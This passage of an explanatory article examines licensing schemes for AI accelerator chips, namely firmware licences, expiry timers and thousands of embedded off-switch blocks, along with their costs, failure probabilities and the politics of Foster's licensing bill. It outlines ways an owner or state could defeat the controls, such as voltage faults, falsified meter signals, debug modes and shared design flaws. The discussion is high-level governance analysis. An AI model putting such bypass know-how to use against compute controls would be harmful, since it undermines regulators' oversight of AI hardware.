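Rounding up at start-up closes this gap. Before it allows any work, the firmware adds a full hour to the saved count and stores the new total. An owner who cuts the power after 59 minutes therefore still uses up 60 minutes of the allowance. An honest owner loses at most an hour's allowance in each power cut, and could avoid that loss in a planned shutdown if the firmware saved the exact count first.

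A back-up capacitor could save the count in an unplanned shutdown as well, by storing enough energy for the controller to write the final figure when the supply fails. A controller drawing one watt for ten milliseconds would use a hundredth of a joule, which a small capacitor can hold. But the capacitor would probably be on the circuit board, where the owner could remove it, so the firmware would have to test it at start-up and go back to rounding up if it was missing.

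Either method needs memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot. Saving every hour for five years would take 43,800 writes, far more than a few hundred fuses could record. Petrie suggests that a chip without such memory generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. An old approval would not match the new request, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

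### Licences with an expiry date

As with flexHEG, an owner could save up licences that count only cycles or operations and use them later. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting another.

An expiry date would be simpler, but it requires a clock the owner can't change. Bill Foster, the congressman and former physicist behind the House version of the Chip Security Act, proposed this approach in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The owner would renew the licence every six months, and the chip would check it whenever it started. Foster says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain a Trusted Platform Module with a suitable timer.

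The timer would have to keep running while the chip was unplugged, probably on a battery, and the firmware would have to treat a dead battery as an expired licence. Otherwise an owner might get another six months by disconnecting the battery. Checking the licence only at start-up is also too weak, because a chip restarted on the last day of its licence could keep running until it was switched off. Petrie wants the firmware to check the meter during operations the chip has to perform often, and the firmware could check the date then too.

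### What firmware licensing could achieve

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and that deployment would be possible within a year. Chip makers might welcome licensing if it let them sell to customers that export controls would otherwise rule out.

For chips already sold, somebody has to persuade the owner to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Neither would persuade a smuggler, whose chips would keep running the old firmware without a licence. The method works much better on new chips that leave the factory with licensing installed and older firmware blocked.

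Even then, licensing depends on one processor. An owner might falsify the signal that reaches the meter, disable the circuit that halts the chip, or use a voltage fault to skip the signature check. A flaw in the processor's permanent start-up code, like the one in Intel's Management Engine, could expose every chip of that model for good. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware licensing, alongside export controls and inspections, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and rightly does not claim perfect security.

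### Thousands of separate off-switches

Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, removes the single point of control. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit among the accelerator's ordinary circuits, and each performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as part of an addition or routing data left or right. A block stops doing its task when its own allowance reaches zero.

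When the chip powers on, every block's allowance of operations is zero. Each block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, and the owner sends all the nonces to the authoriser, the body that issues licences. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, adds to its allowance and starts working. It subtracts one from the allowance for each operation.

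This design avoids many of the firmware version's difficulties. The blocks need no protected memory, because a licence from before a restart does not match the new nonce. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The blocks also hold no secret key for an attacker to steal. An ordinary processor on the chip can collect the nonces and deliver the licences, and an attacker who takes it over can delay the licences but cannot forge them.

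A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Putting 10,000 of these circuits on an H100 would use about 0.5% of its 80 billion transistors. Fitting them in could still complicate the chip's layout, according to the paper.

It also estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kB of nonces, which is roughly 600 blocks at 16 bytes per nonce. A chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kB, and one with 10,000 would send 160 kB. These amounts are trivial for a network but awkward for a data centre that is deliberately kept offline. Encrypted secrets look like random data, as nonces do, so the owner would have no easy way to tell whether the chip was leaking encryption keys. Ten kilobytes could hold more than 300 keys of 32 bytes each.

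If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block renewed its licence twice a day, the authoriser would have to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Its signing key would be in constant use, making it harder to protect than a key for monthly firmware licences, which a regulator could keep in a vault and take out occasionally.

All of this is still only a design, and the paper reports no prototype or simulation of a licensed chip. Its transistor estimate comes from circuits that other researchers have published. In an April 2026 review of on-chip metering, Ansari counted these blocks among the methods that still require research and development.

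### Why many blocks can fail together

The case for using so many blocks rests on how probabilities multiply. Suppose an attacker tries to bypass 1,000 blocks and succeeds with each one 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing them all is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

So an attacker who nearly always beats a single block would unlock only about one chip in 23,000.

That figure assumes the attacker gets one try. About ten blocks would survive the first attempt, and a second attempt on those, with the same success rate, would raise the chance of bypassing all 1,000 to about 90%. The design therefore has to penalize failed attempts. The paper suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance after a voltage fault. It also proposes placing the security transistors right next to the circuits they control, so that a mistake in physically editing the chip is likely to damage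 it.

The figure also depends on one surviving block being able to disable the whole chip. GPU makers routinely switch off faulty compute units and sell the rest as a working product. If ten surviving blocks disabled only ten small units, the attacker would still have most of a GPU. Blocks in the routes that all data has to take would be more effective than blocks inside individual compute units.

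The weakest assumption is that the blocks fail independently. A thousand identical blocks have the same flaws, so someone who discovers how to fool one signature check can probably fool them all. If there is a 5% chance that the shared design contains such a flaw, the chance of losing every block is at least 5%, more than a thousand times the earlier figure, and adding another 9,000 copies would not reduce it. The blocks may also share a power supply, so a single voltage fault could reach all of them. Making each block run its check at a random moment would help against voltage faults, but not against a design flaw.

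The paper's remedy is to put several kinds of block on the same chip, each relying on different assumptions.

| How the block recognises a licence | What it does without | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Random nonce and public-key signature | Stored secrets | Predictable random numbers, or a break in the signature method |
| Block ID and permanent counter, with a public-key signature | Random numbers | Blocks may share the high-voltage source that advances their counters, and an attacker could disable it |
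| Random nonce and a secret AES key | Public-key cryptography | An attacker could extract the key from the block |
| Random nonce and a long list of secret bits | All cryptographic algorithms | Each licence reveals some of the bits |

In the last kind, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence has to contain the 50 that its nonce specifies. An attacker who had kept 100 licences would know at most half of the secret bits, and would typically have to guess 25 of the 50 in a new licence. If the block allowed one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year. That is weak by cryptographic standards, but the attacker would have to repeat the work on every block of this kind.

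With four designs, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all four are flawed is about 1 in 160,000. Using four designs gives this protection only if each kind of block can stop the chip by itself. The designs would still share some risks, because the same factory would make every block and a thief who broke into the authoriser might get the keys for all four kinds. The paper recommends spreading control of the keys among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

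Ansari objects that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no sealed boundary around them. The paper replies that the most common editing tools are too coarse for circuits below 7 nanometres and that an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip. This reply is persuasive if the attacker is a criminal group that wants to unlock 10,000 chips, but less so if it is a state that helped to design or manufacture them.

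### What a licence cannot judge

A security block, like a simple signing module, cannot distinguish weather forecasting from AI training, and it cannot run an auditor's private test. Both jobs still need a programmable processor.

The regulator can add new rules by attaching conditions to the next licence, such as an inspection or a safety report, and the chip does not have to interpret them. But the regulator has to verify these conditions by other means, and can withhold a licence only from a whole chip, not from one job running on it. The paper suggests that later versions of the design might approve particular models or workloads. The blocks would then need a way to recognise them, which would remove some of the simplicity that makes the design attractive.

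Combining a programmable governance processor with off-switches spread across the chip looks better than choosing between them. The processor could examine the work, run the auditor's tests and sign the results. The regulator would use the results to decide whether to grant the next licence, and the off-switches would halt the chip if the regulator refused. An attacker who took over the processor could still obtain licences with false reports. But if an inspector or an informant exposed the fraud, the regulator could stop renewing the licences and the chips would halt, whatever the compromised processor did.

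The licensing key should stay with the regulator. Storing it in the governance processor would let the chip renew its own licence offline, but it would also bring back the single point of failure, because anyone who extracted the key could issue licences that every block on the chip would accept.

Chips could use firmware licensing while chip makers develop the off-switch blocks. In 2024, Petrie expected that the firmware and hardware versions could use identical licences. His later design needs a separate reply to each block's nonce, so the licence format would have to change in the move from firmware to hardware. The legal framework and the process for approving applicants could stay the same.

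### Foster's licensing bill

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported that Foster's planned bill would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, and that the second goal was technically harder. The bill he later introduced called for studying licensing instead of requiring it.

A lawmaker plans a bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to pass a licence check before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The article does not mention a licence period or who would issue the licences.

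In his 2025 talk, Foster described a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection and was empty when the inspectors came back a week or two later. A location check can reveal that the chips have gone, but only a licence can stop them from working. Regular renewal would also give regulators some leverage over companies that stopped reporting what they were doing with large clusters.

Foster said that Nvidia's public documents seemed inconsistent about whether a debug mode could bypass secure boot, and that exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode. His concern was justified, because debug functions have often weakened security processors.

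The politics have become more favourable to the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Foster's party at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Both majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the bill would need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

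### Wrongful and coerced shutdown

A licensed chip stops working unless someone renews its licence, so a lost application or a backlog at the regulator could shut down a data centre whose operator had done nothing wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a different proposal, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a powerful AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Under that proposal, officials would have to decide to intervene, and the company could still refuse.

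Faults in the hardware could do the same. If any one of 1,000 blocks can spoil a chip's work, all of them have to be extremely reliable. To keep wrongful stops to 100 a year among 100,000 chips, each block could fail on average only once in a million years. Using several designs makes an attack less likely to succeed but makes it more likely that at least one design contains an error. If each of four designs has a 5% chance of a flaw that blocks legitimate work, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 19%. The paper argues that chip makers already manage this risk for the many other blocks they buy from suppliers, which is fair, although most of those blocks are not designed to stop the chip.

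To cope with network failures, the paper recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a back-up. This works for chips that stay on, but the blocks lose their allowances when the power fails. A storm or an earthquake can cut off the electricity and the network together, and every chip in the data centre would then need new licences before it could restart, even if the old ones had not expired. Petrie's firmware version is less vulnerable to this because an owner can keep spare licences on the chip.

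The licensing keys are an even larger risk. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips could never get another licence, because nobody could rewire them to accept a new key. The authoriser therefore needs back-ups in several countries, but each extra copy is another that somebody might steal.

A government could also use licences to coerce other countries, for instance by threatening to let an ally's licences expire during a trade dispute. Foster said that the rest of the free world would not accept an American president deciding alone who may run a GPU. He proposed dividing the key among six countries so that any four could issue a licence. No single government could then stop the chips, but any three could by refusing to sign. The arrangement would not protect a buyer outside the group, who would still need at least four foreign governments to sign.

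Longer licences would give everyone more time to settle a dispute or repair a fault, but smuggled chips would also work for longer. With Foster's six-month renewals, a chip stolen just after renewal could work for half a year.

A milder penalty might help more. O'Gara and colleagues note that an unlicensed chip could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. If unlicensed chips kept 10% of their speed, a hospital could keep its most urgent services going while it sorted out a licence, but a smuggler with 10,000 chips would still have the computing power of 1,000 running at full speed.
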